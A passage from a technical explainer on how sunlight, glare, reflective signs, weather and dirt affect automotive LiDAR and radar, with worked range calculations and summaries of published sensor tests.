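Reducing sunlight to a sixteenth therefore doubles the maximum range, and reducing it to a tenth increases the range by 78%. In practice the gain is often smaller, because electrical noise remains when the sunlight is gone. The table shows how the maximum range changes relative to full sun, assuming that infrared light falls in proportion to illuminance.

| Light on the target | Sunlight is the only noise | Electrical noise equals sunlight noise in full sun |
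| --- | --- | --- |
| Full sun, 100,000 lux | 1 | 1 |
| Open shade, 10,000 lux | 1.78 | 1.16 |
| Under a bridge, 1,000 lux | 3.16 | 1.19 |
| Complete darkness | no limit from sunlight | 1.19 |

A cast shadow therefore slightly helps a LiDAR. A camera may record a pedestrian in the shade of a bridge 100 metres ahead as a nearly black shape, but that pedestrian returns the same 195 nanowatts of laser light as one in the sun, with less noise. The benefit may be a little larger than the table suggests, because shaded surfaces are lit by light from the blue sky, which contains relatively little infrared.

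The background light a LiDAR receives depends on the light falling on the target and on anything else in the detector's view. In a dark tunnel, it still receives the full solar background when it measures a sunlit lorry outside. But unlike a camera, it doesn't have to adjust an exposure time to the change in light at the exit.

The maximum range also has little bearing on objects well inside it. At 50 metres, the echo from Guo's target is about 780 nanowatts, or 250 times the fluctuation from full sunlight, so the pulse produces one point with or without sunlight. The number of points on a nearby car depends on how many laser beams hit it and hardly at all on the ambient light. Sunlight should first remove points from dark objects near the limit of the sensor's range.

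The edge of a shadow should not appear in the point cloud, because the distances on both sides of it are the same and the intensity of each return depends on how well the surface reflects the laser. White lane paint has higher intensity values than asphalt, but sunlit and shaded asphalt have similar values. Lane-detection software can mistake the straight shadow of a guard rail for a lane marking in a camera image, but it is much less likely to do so when it uses LiDAR intensity.

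### How designers reduce the effect of sunlight

A filter in front of the detector blocks most wavelengths other than the laser's. In Guo's example, it lets through 29.4 watts per square metre, about 3% of full sunlight, which corresponds to a band very roughly 40 nanometres wide. By the fourth-root law, halving the band would increase the range by up to 19%. But the filter has to pass the laser's wavelength at every operating temperature. The wavelength of a common edge-emitting laser diode shifts by about 0.3 nanometres per degree Celsius, so the band needs about 30 nanometres to cover a temperature range of 100 degrees. Guo notes that the wavelength of surface-emitting lasers shifts less, which allows a narrower filter.

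Halving each detector's viewing angle cuts the solar background to a quarter and the noise to half, which increases the range by up to 41%. However, the view must still cover the whole laser spot. If the laser and receiver shift out of alignment, a very narrow view cuts off part of the echo along with the sunlight.

Within the eye-safety limits, designers can put the same energy into a shorter pulse with a higher peak power. A shorter pulse needs faster electronics, which admit more noise. In Guo's range formula, doubling the peak power alone increases the range by 41%, but doubling it while halving the pulse length increases the range by only about 19%.

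One type of LiDAR detector, the avalanche photodiode, multiplies the current from incoming light by around 100, and its output rises with the strength of the light. Another, the single-photon avalanche diode, multiplies the current by about a million, so one photon can trigger it. After each trigger it can't detect light for a few nanoseconds, and it can't distinguish one photon from several that arrive together, so designers combine many of these diodes into an array and count how many fire.

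Sunlight triggers some of the diodes in such an array before an echo arrives. Guo's example has 400 single-photon diodes, each unable to detect light for 6 nanoseconds after firing. With a solar background of 25 nanowatts, his formula shows that about 126 of them have already fired when an echo arrives, compared with about 15 in open shade with a tenth of the light. The array also registers just 22% of the photons, compared with 70% for the avalanche photodiode. In Guo's simulation, the avalanche photodiode therefore had the longer range in full sunlight, but the single-photon array overtook it once the background was weak enough. The single-photon array gains more at night because electrical noise hardly affects it. The crossover depends on the design, and newer arrays that register more photons would do better in the sun.

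**Wavelength.** Sunlight at ground level is roughly a third as strong at 1,550 nanometres as at 905, which increases the range by only about 30% under the fourth-root law. Eye-safety rules also permit higher laser power at 1,550 nanometres, which can matter more because range rises with the square root of laser power, so quadrupling the power doubles the range. But silicon detectors stop working at around 1,000 nanometres, and Li and Ibanez-Guzman write that the indium gallium arsenide detectors needed at 1,550 nanometres are less efficient than silicon ones. Whether a 1,550-nanometre LiDAR works better in sunlight therefore depends on how much of the permitted power it uses and how good its detectors are.

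### Why frequency-modulated LiDAR rejects sunlight

A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR sends out a continuous laser beam whose frequency rises and falls, and keeps a small part of the beam as a reference. By the time an echo returns, the reference has changed frequency. The echo and the reference combine on the detector to produce a beat, a slower oscillation at the difference between their frequencies. The beat frequency increases with the time the light takes to return.

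Suppose the laser's frequency rises by 1 gigahertz in 10 microseconds and then falls at the same rate. An echo from 100 metres arrives after 667 nanoseconds, during which the laser's frequency has changed by 66.7 megahertz. If the target approaches at 1.5 metres per second, the Doppler shift at 1,550 nanometres is about 1.9 megahertz. This shift lowers the beat frequency to 64.8 megahertz while the laser's frequency rises and increases it to 68.6 megahertz while the laser's frequency falls. The average of the two beat frequencies gives the distance, and half their difference gives the speed.

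Sunlight has no fixed relationship to the reference beam, so it doesn't produce a steady beat. *Understanding the physics of coherent LiDAR* (Piggott, 2020) explains that the receiver responds only to light very close in frequency to its own laser. The electronics cover perhaps a few hundred megahertz. At 1,550 nanometres, 150 megahertz corresponds to about a thousandth of a nanometre, so the receiver acts as a filter tens of thousands of times narrower than the one in Guo's pulsed LiDAR. It also accepts only one optical mode, meaning one narrow beam shape and one polarisation. Most sunlight entering the lens doesn't match this mode.

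The remaining sunlight is extremely weak, even when the receiver points straight at the sun. In *Thermal-light heterodyne spectroscopy with frequency comb calibration*, Fredrick, Olsen and colleagues (2021) pointed a receiver of this kind at the sun to study its spectrum. They calculate that it can collect only about 5 picowatts of sunlight in a 150-megahertz band at 1,550 nanometres, and the signal-to-noise ratio they measured agreed with the theory. By their formula, this is about 0.25 photons per mode. The receiver's own noise, which comes from the randomly arriving photons of the reference beam, is equivalent to one photon per mode, so pointing an ideal FMCW LiDAR straight at the sun would raise its noise by about a quarter. A sunlit white wall is about 46,000 times dimmer than the sun's disc, so it would raise the noise by only a few parts per million.

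In one scene from the driving dataset *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026), the camera image has severe sun glare, but the FMCW LiDAR still measures the distance and speed of the surrounding objects, as the physics predicts. But most of the researchers work for Aeva, which makes the sensor, and a scene chosen as an illustration doesn't show how often the sensor fails.

The same selectivity makes FMCW LiDAR harder to build. Piggott estimates that it needs a few dozen photons for reliable detection, whereas a pulsed LiDAR could in principle work with single photons. Piggott, Jiang and colleagues at Waymo calculate in *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025) that at long range an FMCW receiver collects about a quarter as much of the returning light as a pulsed receiver of similar size. FMCW therefore has no automatic advantage in range in complete darkness,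 where there is no sunlight to reject.

The narrow beam also limits how fast the sensor can scan. While the light travels to the target and back, a rotating sensor turns slightly, so it points at a different spot from the one it lit. At ten rotations a second, the offset is about 4 millimetres at 100 metres and 17 millimetres at 200 metres. In an example from Piggott and colleagues, the beam leaves the sensor with a radius of 10 millimetres. They conclude that spinning an FMCW sensor this fast is impractical for targets much beyond 100 metres. They expect a robotaxi's FMCW LiDARs to need specially designed chips and several watts of laser power in total. A simple FMCW sensor also mixes up multiple echoes from one beam, which occur at the edges of objects and in spray or foliage.

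The laser has to be of unusually high quality. Its light must stay coherent over the measured distance, meaning that its waves keep a predictable rhythm. Otherwise the beat becomes weaker and less sharp, according to the review *SPADs and SiPMs Arrays for Long-Range High-Speed Light Detection and Ranging (LiDAR)* (2021). FMCW sensors are on the market despite these problems. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists one from Aeva with a reported range of 250 metres for dark targets, but describes the technology as still more expensive than pulsed LiDAR.

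### Measurements by day and night

Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of pulsed LiDARs in different light, described in *MR-LiDAR*. They placed four LiDARs with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams, one after another, on the same stand beside a straight campus road in China. A car and an SUV drove past at 10 km/h, from 80 metres away on one side to 80 metres away on the other. They ran the drives both on a sunny day at 28,256 lux and at night at 81 lux, then compared frames in which the vehicle was within 15 centimetres of the same position along the road.

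Each of the eight combinations of sensor and vehicle had between 106 and 493 matched pairs of frames. The median ratio of daytime to night-time points ranged from 0.98 to 1.04. The typical number of points therefore differed by 4% at most, although daylight was about 350 times as strong as the night-time light. Some combinations had slightly more points by day and others slightly fewer, so the differences are more likely to come from the vehicle's exact path than from sunlight.

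This is good evidence for vehicles at short and medium distances, but it doesn't test the fourth-root law. If sunlight were the only source of noise, a 350-fold drop in light would increase the maximum range by a factor of 4.3. The test couldn't have detected such a change, because the vehicles were never more than about 80 metres away. Several other features of the test limit its scope:

- The sensors stood 1.5 metres above the ground at the roadside and did not move.
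- The daylight was less than a third as strong as full noon sun, and the team did not test the sensors with the sun in view.
- The night-time drives included only the car and the SUV. Bicycles and e-bikes, which return far fewer points, appeared only by day.
- The team removed frames with fewer than 40 points on the target. If sunlight had reduced a vehicle to 30 points, that frame would not have counted. For the car, this rule limited the 16-beam sensor to about 20 metres.

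An outdoor experiment in Germany gave a similar result. For *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) recorded data from three pulsed LiDARs on an airfield over six months. The targets stood 50 to 66 metres away and reflected half of the light that hit them. The intensity of the returns did not vary with the brightness of the surroundings for any of the sensors. But targets this reflective and this close return strong echoes, so this experiment did not test faint ones either.

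In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* (2023), Park, Cho and colleagues at Hyundai and a Korean research institute found a larger effect when they shone an artificial sun towards a 905-nanometre Valeo sensor in a laboratory. At 80,000 lux, the average intensity of the returns from a reference target was 47% lower than without the lamp, but the number of points fell by only 1.6%. Sunlight can't weaken the laser echo, so the drop in intensity must come from the receiver, perhaps because it lowers its gain in bright light. Strong sunlight may therefore affect software that uses intensity, for example to find lane markings, even when the shape of the point cloud stays the same.

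Park and colleagues also followed a white car on a straight road by day and by night, and the sensor recorded more points at night when the car was 10 to 50 metres ahead. They suggest that sunlight weakened the signal during the day. This contradicts the results of Cui and colleagues, and the distances make the explanation doubtful, since noise from sunlight should remove distant points first. The team did not match the car's positions as closely, so differences between the drives may explain some of the difference in points. Still, only their test used a moving car, and a weaker or differently tuned sensor could lose points in daylight that the four roadside sensors kept.

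Sunlight can also make the measured distances slightly less precise. *Performance Evaluation of MEMS-Based Automotive LiDAR Sensor and Its Simulation Model* (2023) reports that the distance error for a car 20 metres away rose to 14.2 millimetres in daylight, and attributes this to background noise. An error this small matters for calibrating a sensor but makes no practical difference to detecting a car.

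The main exception for pulsed LiDAR is the sun itself, which affects only the beams that point almost directly at it. The sun's disc is close to a million times as bright as the 10% target in Guo's example. If it filled a detector's view, the noise would rise about a thousandfold and the maximum range would fall to roughly a thirtieth, or about 10 metres, assuming the detector did not saturate first.

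Linnhoff and colleagues observed the effect at sunrise. Their Velodyne and Blickfeld sensors produced false returns in the direction of the sun. These appeared at all distances within the sensors' range, as expected when noise crosses the threshold at random times. In one recording from the Blickfeld sensor, 90% of the false returns lay within 3 degrees of the sun's centre. The Velodyne sensor began to produce them at about 20,000 lux. Sunlight reflected from a parked car caused further false returns in both sensors. The Ouster sensor produced none in either case, though all three sensors use the same measuring principle and similar wavelengths. The team attributed such differences to hardware and signal processing that only the manufacturers know in detail.

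## Where LiDAR loses objects

A strong enough light shining into a LiDAR's receiver can erase part of the point cloud, although sunlight on the scene barely changes it. *LIBRE* (Carballo, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) tested ten spinning LiDARs, one at a time, on a car in a 200-metre indoor weather chamber in Japan. In the strong-light test, the car drove towards a 6-kilowatt xenon lamp that produced 200,000 lux at the sensor from 40 metres away. Near that distance, the LiDARs returned almost no data from the test targets, the road or the wall ahead. All of these reappeared in dimmer parts of the track.

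A low sun is much weaker than this lamp. Linnhoff and colleagues measured 18,000 to 36,000 lux in one recording with the sun in view, and even the noon sun provides only about 100,000. Carballo and colleagues don't expect such strong light at the horizon, but they warn that it could affect a LiDAR mounted at a steep tilt. The lux figure may also understate the lamp's effect, because lux measures only visible light and xenon lamps emit strongly between 800 and 1,000 nanometres, where all ten sensors operate.

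The sensors are also old, since the team recorded the data in 2019. Later tests had better results under milder conditions. Park and colleagues exposed a Valeo sensor to 80,000 lux, and the target attached to the bottom of the lamp lost only 1.6% of its points. Linnhoff and colleagues recorded false returns at sunrise but did not measure lost objects. More than half of the affected beams from their Blickfeld sensor produced three false echoes each. Neither team tested at close to 200,000 lux, so it is unclear how a current LiDAR would perform in the *LIBRE* test. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still lists direct and reflected sunlight among the causes of missed LiDAR targets.

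Another car's LiDAR is also a strong light source, and it may emit at the wavelength that the receiver's filter lets through. Park and colleagues counted 18,111 false points when a second LiDAR faced theirs from 1 metre away, and 467 at 3 metres. This suggests that interference, at least between two sensors, matters mainly in very close traffic.

### Dark, slanted and shiny surfaces

A LiDAR also misses an object if too little laser light comes back from it. *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* describes measurements on matt test panels. The intensity of the returned light was proportional to the panel's reflectivity and to the cosine of the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, so it fell as the panel tilted away from the beam. The maximum range changes with the square root of each factor, as it does with laser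 power.

According to *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), dark car paints can absorb up to 95% of the laser light. The LiDAR in Guo's example has a range of up to 350 metres for a surface that reflects 10% of the light. The range drops to about 250 metres if the surface reflects only 5%, and to about 145 metres if it is also tilted by 70 degrees.

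Lötscher, Baumann and colleagues measured a larger drop with a small indoor LiDAR on a model racing car in *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023). The LiDAR detected white plastic tubes at 10 metres, its specified limit, but black ones only up to 3 metres away. By the square-root rule, the black tubes returned less than a tenth as much light. A radar and an infrared stereo camera detected the black tubes at least as far away as the white ones.

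The effect on real cars can be smaller. Park and colleagues followed a black car and a white car of the same model at night, up to 100 metres away. The black car's echoes were weaker, but it had almost the same number of points as the white car at every distance. A weaker echo still produces a point as long as it stays above the detection threshold.

Shiny surfaces cause a different problem. They reflect the beam in one direction instead of scattering it, so the LiDAR receives an echo only if the surface faces it almost squarely. In *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021), a LiDAR recorded a single point on the front of a car without a number plate at 30 to 50 metres. With some paint colours and orientations, it stopped detecting the front at 25 to 30 metres. The same LiDAR detected a stop sign and the rear of a car with its number plate at about 114 metres.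 Rear reflectors may also help explain the result for the black car, which Park and colleagues measured from behind.

Water makes a road behave more like a mirror. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (Schalling, Ljungberg and Mohan, 2019) cites, in a literature review, a loss of about 10% in reflectivity for wet surfaces, but a continuous film of water on a road can cause a much larger loss. Distant road points disappear first because the beam meets the water at a shallower angle. For a LiDAR 2 metres above the road, that angle is 11 degrees at a distance of 10 metres and 3 degrees at 40 metres. A smooth film reflects about 30% of the light forwards at 10 metres and about 73% at 40 metres, and the light that gets through loses a similar share on its way back out.

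Light that a wet road reflects forwards can hit another object and return by the same path. The LiDAR's software calculates each point's position as if the beam had travelled in a straight line. If the beam hits the road at 20 metres and then a lorry 10 metres further on, the software places a point 30 metres away and 1 metre below the road. Glass can also produce these mirror images. A clean, uncoated pane reflects only about 4% of the light at each surface and lets most of the rest through, so a LiDAR may measure what is behind a glass wall and miss the wall.

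### Road signs that create false points

Road signs, number plates and safety vests contain retroreflectors, which send light back towards its source from almost any angle. The sheeting on a road sign can return roughly ten thousand times as much laser light as the same area of a dark coat. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley et al., 2026) explains how this causes glare inside a LiDAR. Some of the light reflects and scatters between the lens and the detector array, and lands on pixels that should receive light from other directions. If one ten-thousandth of the sign's light reaches such a pixel, the pixel records an echo as strong as one from a dark coat at the sign's distance.

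The stray light arrives at almost the same time as the sign's own echo, so the false points lie at the sign's distance. An overhead motorway sign can appear as a wall across the road and make the car brake. Glare can also hide real objects, such as a child standing beneath a stop sign. If the child is at nearly the same distance as the sign, the child's echo merges with the stray light. At other distances, a sensor that reports only the strongest echo may report the false one instead of the child's.

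This problem matters more with newer LiDAR designs. Gump and colleagues note that the Velodyne HDL-64E, an older spinning scanner, had two groups of 32 detectors behind separate optics and switched on only one detector in each group at a time to prevent this glare. Newer solid-state LiDARs place large arrays of single-photon detectors behind one shared lens, as in a camera. Many widely used datasets come from the older type and contain little of this glare, so good detection scores on them are weak evidence that newer sensors handle signs well.

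The team removes glare using a measurement of how each sensor's optics spread light. The software first corrects the brightest echoes, because single-photon detectors undercount very strong light and time it slightly too early. For up to three echoes per pixel, it then predicts how much light could have come from bright objects elsewhere in the view, and keeps the echo that is hardest to explain as glare. In tests with a commercial sensor kit, this removed much of the glare while preserving real objects. ISO, the international standards body, includes both ghost points and this glare, also called blooming, in its draft test standard for automotive LiDAR.

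### Distant and partly hidden people

LiDAR can miss an object that reflects plenty of light if the object falls between its beams. The 16-beam Velodyne sensor in the *LIBRE* tests has beams 2 degrees apart vertically and a specified range of 100 metres. At that distance, the beams are 3.5 metres apart, so a 1.7-metre pedestrian has only about an even chance of being hit by one. The 128-beam model, with beams as little as 0.11 degrees apart, would put about a dozen points on the same pedestrian.

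A sensor with more beams does not always record more points on an object. Carballo and colleagues compared the expected and measured numbers of points on reflective panels at 5 to 180 metres. The 128-beam sensor recorded very nearly the expected number. One 64-beam sensor lost points rapidly within the first 20 metres, and beyond 35 metres it recorded about as many as sensors with fewer beams.

Occlusion gaps reduce the number of points further. In the earlier example, the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road and the car's roof edge is 20 metres away. The lowest beam that clears the roof is 1.25 metres above the road 10 metres behind that edge. A child 1.1 metres tall standing there gets no points, and a 1.7-metre adult gets points only on the top 45 centimetres. Software therefore has to treat the gap as unknown space, not empty road.

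### Fog, rain, snow, spray and dust

Airborne particles cause attenuation, meaning that they absorb or scatter part of the beam on its way out and again on its way back. If α is the rate of loss per metre, the share of the light that survives the round trip to a target at distance R is:

exp(−2αR)

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a light beam remains, so α is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. Fog droplets are large enough to weaken near-infrared light about as much as visible light. With a visibility of 200 metres, α is 0.015, so for a target at 100 metres the surviving share is exp(−3), or about 5%. The echo from the dark target in Guo's example falls from 195 nanowatts to about 10, below the detection threshold of 16. The table shows results of the same calculation for other visibilities, leaving out light that the fog itself reflects.

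| Visibility | Share surviving 100 m and back | Maximum range for a 10% target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air | nearly all | 350 m |
| 2,000 m | 74% | 243 m |
| 500 m | 30% | 146 m |
| 200 m | 5% | 90 m |
| 50 m | 0.0006% | 37 m |

More laser power helps little in fog. Quadrupling it doubles the range in clear air, but at a visibility of 200 metres it extends the range only from 90 to 118 metres. This weakens one argument for 1,550-nanometre LiDARs. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues write in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) that these sensors appear to perform better in heavy fog because they emit more power. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) cites the opposite result, a 905-nanometre module that measured up to 60% further in fog than a 1,550-nanometre one. Differences in the modules' power and detectors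 could explain the disagreement.

Particles also reflect light back into the receiver (backscatter). Droplets close to the sensor produce the strongest echoes, because echoes weaken with the square of the distance. In the fog chamber, Carballo and colleagues found a ring of false points around every LiDAR. In natural fog, Linnhoff and colleagues found that 95% of the Ouster sensor's false points were usually within half a metre of it, while most of the Blickfeld sensor's were between 3 and 10 metres away. The Velodyne sensor produced almost none in the fog, although it had produced some in direct sun, where the Ouster had produced none.

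**Fog.** The *LIBRE* fog test ran from a visibility of 10 metres until it exceeded 80. In the dense fog, the LiDARs detected little except parts of the white road markings and reflective panels. Linnhoff and colleagues object that a highly automated car would probably not be allowed to drive in fog this dense. In their own outdoor test, the three sensors began to lose points rapidly in much thinner fog, at a visibility of around 2,000 metres. The targets were 50 to 66 metres away and reflected half the light. At that visibility, the formula predicts a loss of only 18% of the light at 66 metres, which should leave such bright targets easy to detect. The fog may have been thicker in front of the LiDARs than at the visibility sensor, which pointed the other way, and water may have settled on the sensor covers.

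**Rain.** Raindrops block much less light than the same amount of water in fog. The chamber's larger raindrops were 1.4 millimetres across and its fog droplets 7.5 micrometres, so splitting one such raindrop into fog droplets would increase the area that blocks the beam nearly 190 times. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which models both sensors over 200 metres, concludes that rain affects LiDAR mainly by creating false points from drops. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection with Automotive Radar* (2024) calculates that rain weakens LiDAR slightly less than radar in relative terms, while fog weakens it far more.

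The *LIBRE* rain test is weak evidence because most of the sensors detected the sprinkler water as vertical pillars. In natural rain, Linnhoff and colleagues found that the sensors began to lose points on the targets at about 10 millimetres per hour. The Velodyne sensor lost all three targets at about 50 millimetres per hour, while the other two sensors lost only the furthest one, at about 70. In the same storms, up to a fifth of the Blickfeld sensor's beams produced a false point in the air.

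*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) found that even light rain caused LiDAR to lose information and reduced the intensity of its returns in test drives. The outdoor station's sensors were under a roof, whereas a moving car's sensor cover gets wet, which may explain the difference in results.

**Snow.** In the snowfall that Linnhoff and colleagues recorded, the targets lost hardly any points, but heavier snow may be much worse. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, tested L4DR, a detection network that combines LiDAR with radar. Its average precision in bird's-eye view was 68% in normal weather, 32% in heavy snow and 81% in fog. Its training data included neither heavy snow nor fog. Since it scored higher in fog than in normal weather, the scenes for each kind of weather must differ in difficulty, and snow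 may not account for the whole drop.

For *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021), Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues released clouds of flour, cement and chalk-like powder 6 metres in front of two LiDARs in a garage. The sensors still detected a car at 16 metres and a lorry at 40 metres through a thin cloud, but a dense cloud hid both completely and produced a strong echo of its own. According to Dreissig and colleagues, spray from other vehicles forms clusters of points, so it can look like a solid object.

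**Dirt on the sensor.** A dirty cover can be worse than particles in the air. In *AVD* (2026), a wheelchair's LiDAR kept 96% of its valid readings in mist and 93% in dust, but only 77% when something blocked part of its opening. Park and colleagues drove through puddles off-road for a day, and mud made their LiDAR's cover almost opaque. When they recreated this in a laboratory, the sensor lost up to 99.9% of the points on a target 5 metres away. Such a failure is easy to notice, and a later section covers how software recognises it.

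### Filters that remove weather points

Raindrops and snowflakes often produce isolated points, so a simple filter deletes any point that has too few neighbours within a fixed radius. Dreissig and colleagues point out that this is a problem for distant objects, whose points are also far apart. If a LiDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.33 degrees vertically, neighbouring points on a pedestrian are about 3 and 6 centimetres apart at 10 metres, but 35 and 58 centimetres apart at 100 metres. A filter that requires a neighbour within 30 centimetres would keep the near pedestrian and delete the distant one.

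An improved version increases the radius with distance. This works fairly well because most weather points are close to the sensor. In Linnhoff and colleagues' rain recordings, 95% of these points were within 18 metres for all three LiDARs. However, Dreissig and colleagues write that adjusting the radius this way takes too much computing time for driving, though some newer filters need less.

Rain noise can be hard to identify from neighbouring points alone. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compared two LiDAR models in the same heavy rain. One produced scattered noise, but the other produced clusters that a measure of neighbouring points could not distinguish from real surfaces. Adding intensity to the measure distinguished them, because the rain points were faint. Other filters also delete faint points, but dark coats and slanted black car doors produce faint points too,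 so a filter strict enough to remove all the spray may also remove a person in dark clothes.

Some LiDARs report several echoes per beam, which can help because a raindrop usually blocks only part of a beam and the rest can continue to the object behind it. The benefit was small in Linnhoff and colleagues' tests. With one exception, the Blickfeld sensor's second echo detected the targets in fewer than 4% of beams in rain, and in fewer than 0.3% in fog. Comparing successive scans is another option, because a raindrop is gone by the next scan while a pedestrian is still there. But at ten scans per second, a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 3 metres while waiting for the second scan.

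### What a point cloud leaves out

Even in clear air, a point cloud lacks information that drivers need. The filter that keeps out sunlight also blocks nearly all the light from a traffic signal, and the housing has the same shape whichever lamp is lit. A car also produces the same points whether its brake lights and indicators are on or off, so a LiDAR can detect that the car ahead is slowing down or changing lanes only after it has started to do so.

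Print and paint are too thin for LiDAR to measure, so they can appear only in the intensity values. Intensity often shows lane markings and road arrows. Black letters on a reflective sign also differ in intensity from their background, but the points are usually too far apart for the letters to be readable. At 50 metres, beams separated by 0.11 degrees are nearly 10 centimetres apart, so about three rows of points land on a digit 30 centimetres high. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels records the same digit 12 pixels high. Intensity also changes with distance, angle and moisture, so a faded marking on dry asphalt and a new one under water can have similar values.

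The missing detail can be an advantage for other uses. *LiDAR for Crowd Management* (2026) recommends LiDAR for monitoring crowds partly because point clouds contain no facial features, skin tone or fine text. A car has to get this kind of visual detail from a camera. The camera can often capture it even in the dark, because traffic lights and brake lights produce their own light and road signs reflect the headlamps.

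## Radar and infrared sensors in darkness, glare and fog

Radar loses far less signal in fog than cameras and LiDAR do because its waves are much longer. A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, about 500 times the width of the droplets in the fog chamber where Carballo and colleagues tested LiDARs.

Fog droplets are much smaller than a radar's wavelength, so they barely disturb the wave. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres contains roughly half a gram of water per cubic metre. By the standard formula for such small droplets, a radar signal loses about 7% of its power in this fog when it travels 100 metres and back. Only 0.0006% of a laser pulse survives the same trip. In *L4DR*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted points in recordings from real bad weather. The number of LiDAR points clearly fell, but the number of radar points showed no clear link with the weather.

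Rain has more effect, because a raindrop 1.4 millimetres across is more than a third of the radar's wavelength. *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (Li, Bamminger and colleagues, 2023) cites a simulation in which an extreme 150 millimetres of rain per hour cut a radar's range to 45% of normal. A film of water on the radar's cover weakens the signal further.

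Sunlight has almost no effect on radar, because the sun emits very little power at radar wavelengths. By a rough calculation, pointing a typical car radar straight at the sun would raise the noise in its receiver by about 2%. Radar also has no exposure to adjust when the car leaves a tunnel.

### Why radar has poor angular resolution

The long wavelength also causes radar's main weakness. A radar finds the direction of an echo by comparing when the wave reaches different parts of its antenna. A wave from straight ahead reaches both edges at the same time, while a wave from an angle θ to one side travels an extra D × sin θ to reach the far edge of an antenna of width D. The radar can separate the two directions only if this extra distance is about one wavelength, λ. For small angles in radians, this gives:

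θ ≈ λ / D

For the 10-centimetre antenna in the earlier example, θ is 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees, so its beam is nearly 4 metres wide at 100 metres. To resolve 0.1 degrees, about the beam spacing of a good LiDAR, a radar would need an antenna 2.2 metres wide, wider than most cars. A 905-nanometre laser needs an aperture of about half a millimetre for the same resolution.

Radar can often use distance and speed to separate objects that it can't separate by direction. Most car radars send out a series of chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. As *RadarXFormer* (2026) explains, the radar calculates distance from the echo within each chirp, speed from the changes between chirps, and direction from the differences between antennas. With a chirp that sweeps through 1 gigahertz, it can separate objects whose distances differ by 15 centimetres. But the Doppler shift, which the radar uses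 to measure speed, reveals only motion towards or away from the radar, so a pedestrian crossing directly ahead has the same closing speed as a parked car.

Pedestrians also return weak echoes. A radar beam usually spreads well beyond its target, and the echo spreads again on the way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. If a pedestrian reflects a hundredth as much as a car, which is typical, a radar that detects the car at 250 metres detects the pedestrian only up to about 80 metres.

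Huang and colleagues compare results for the same type of detection network on radar and LiDAR points from the Dutch city of Delft. The average precision for pedestrians was 31% with radar and 56% with LiDAR, and for cyclists it was 65% and 75%. The radar network scored lower even though it combined five scans and the LiDAR network used only one.

### Ghosts, stopped cars and imaging radar

Roads and metal barriers are smooth compared with a 4-millimetre wave, so they often reflect radar like mirrors. If a guardrail runs 3 metres to the right of the car ahead, part of the signal bounces off the rail to the car and returns the same way, and the radar places a second car 6 metres to the right of the real one, beyond the rail. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists these false detections among radar's main problems, along with unwanted echoes from the road, guardrails and nearby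 vehicles. Software can remove many of the false points, but it also removes some real ones. At the setting Huang and colleagues chose, their filter removed about 95% of the noise points and 22% of the points on real road users.

Stopped cars are also difficult for radar, because their speed doesn't distinguish them from other stationary objects. If a car is driving at 30 metres per second, a stopped car, a guardrail and a road sign straight ahead all approach it at that speed. Conventional radar doesn't measure height either, so a sign above the lane can look like a car in it. Braking for every such echo would be dangerous, so many driver-assistance systems have given stationary echoes little weight unless a camera confirms them. The software may therefore ignore a strong radar echo from a stopped car.

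Four-dimensional imaging radar measures height as well as distance, horizontal direction and speed, using antennas arranged both vertically and horizontally. Each pair of transmitter and receiver works like a separate antenna, so 12 transmitters and 16 receivers work like 192 antennas. At 100 metres, a sign 5 metres above the radar is 2.9 degrees higher than a car, just enough for an array 8 centimetres tall to tell them apart. At 200 metres the angle is half as large, and the array can no longer separate them.

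Even 4D radars produce sparser and less complete point clouds than LiDAR (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*). The usual processing also discards weak echoes before the detection network receives the data. Because radar models differ in their antennas and processing, a network trained on data from one may work poorly with another.

Small single-chip radars have especially poor angular resolution. *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) reports that a network trained on a large dataset can recover much finer detail from a single frame. But such a network relies partly on what roads usually look like, so the added detail is less reliable for unusual objects.

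### Track tests of cameras, radar and LiDAR

Li and colleagues, based mainly at Graz University of Technology, compared a car's Mobileye camera, Continental radar and 16-beam RoboSense LiDAR under an outdoor sprinkler system that covers 100 metres of road in Austria. They drove seven manoeuvres, such as following another car or letting one cut in, at two speeds and three times in each condition. The 278 usable runs produced more than 80,000 detections per sensor. A reference system on the roof, accurate to about 3 centimetres sideways, provided the true positions. The table shows the average error in the sideways position of the other cars.

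| Condition | Camera (cm) | LiDAR (cm) | Radar (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry road by day | 1.9 | 1.5 | 45.3 |
| Wet road by day | 11.1 | 2.1 | 43.9 |
| Rain at 25 mm/h by day | 1.0 | 4.6 | 47.2 |
| Rain at 100 mm/h by day | 3.0 | 7.3 | 50.7 |
| Dry road at night | 6.4 | 3.5 | 45.8 |
| Rain at 25 mm/h at night | 8.8 | 6.3 | 54.5 |

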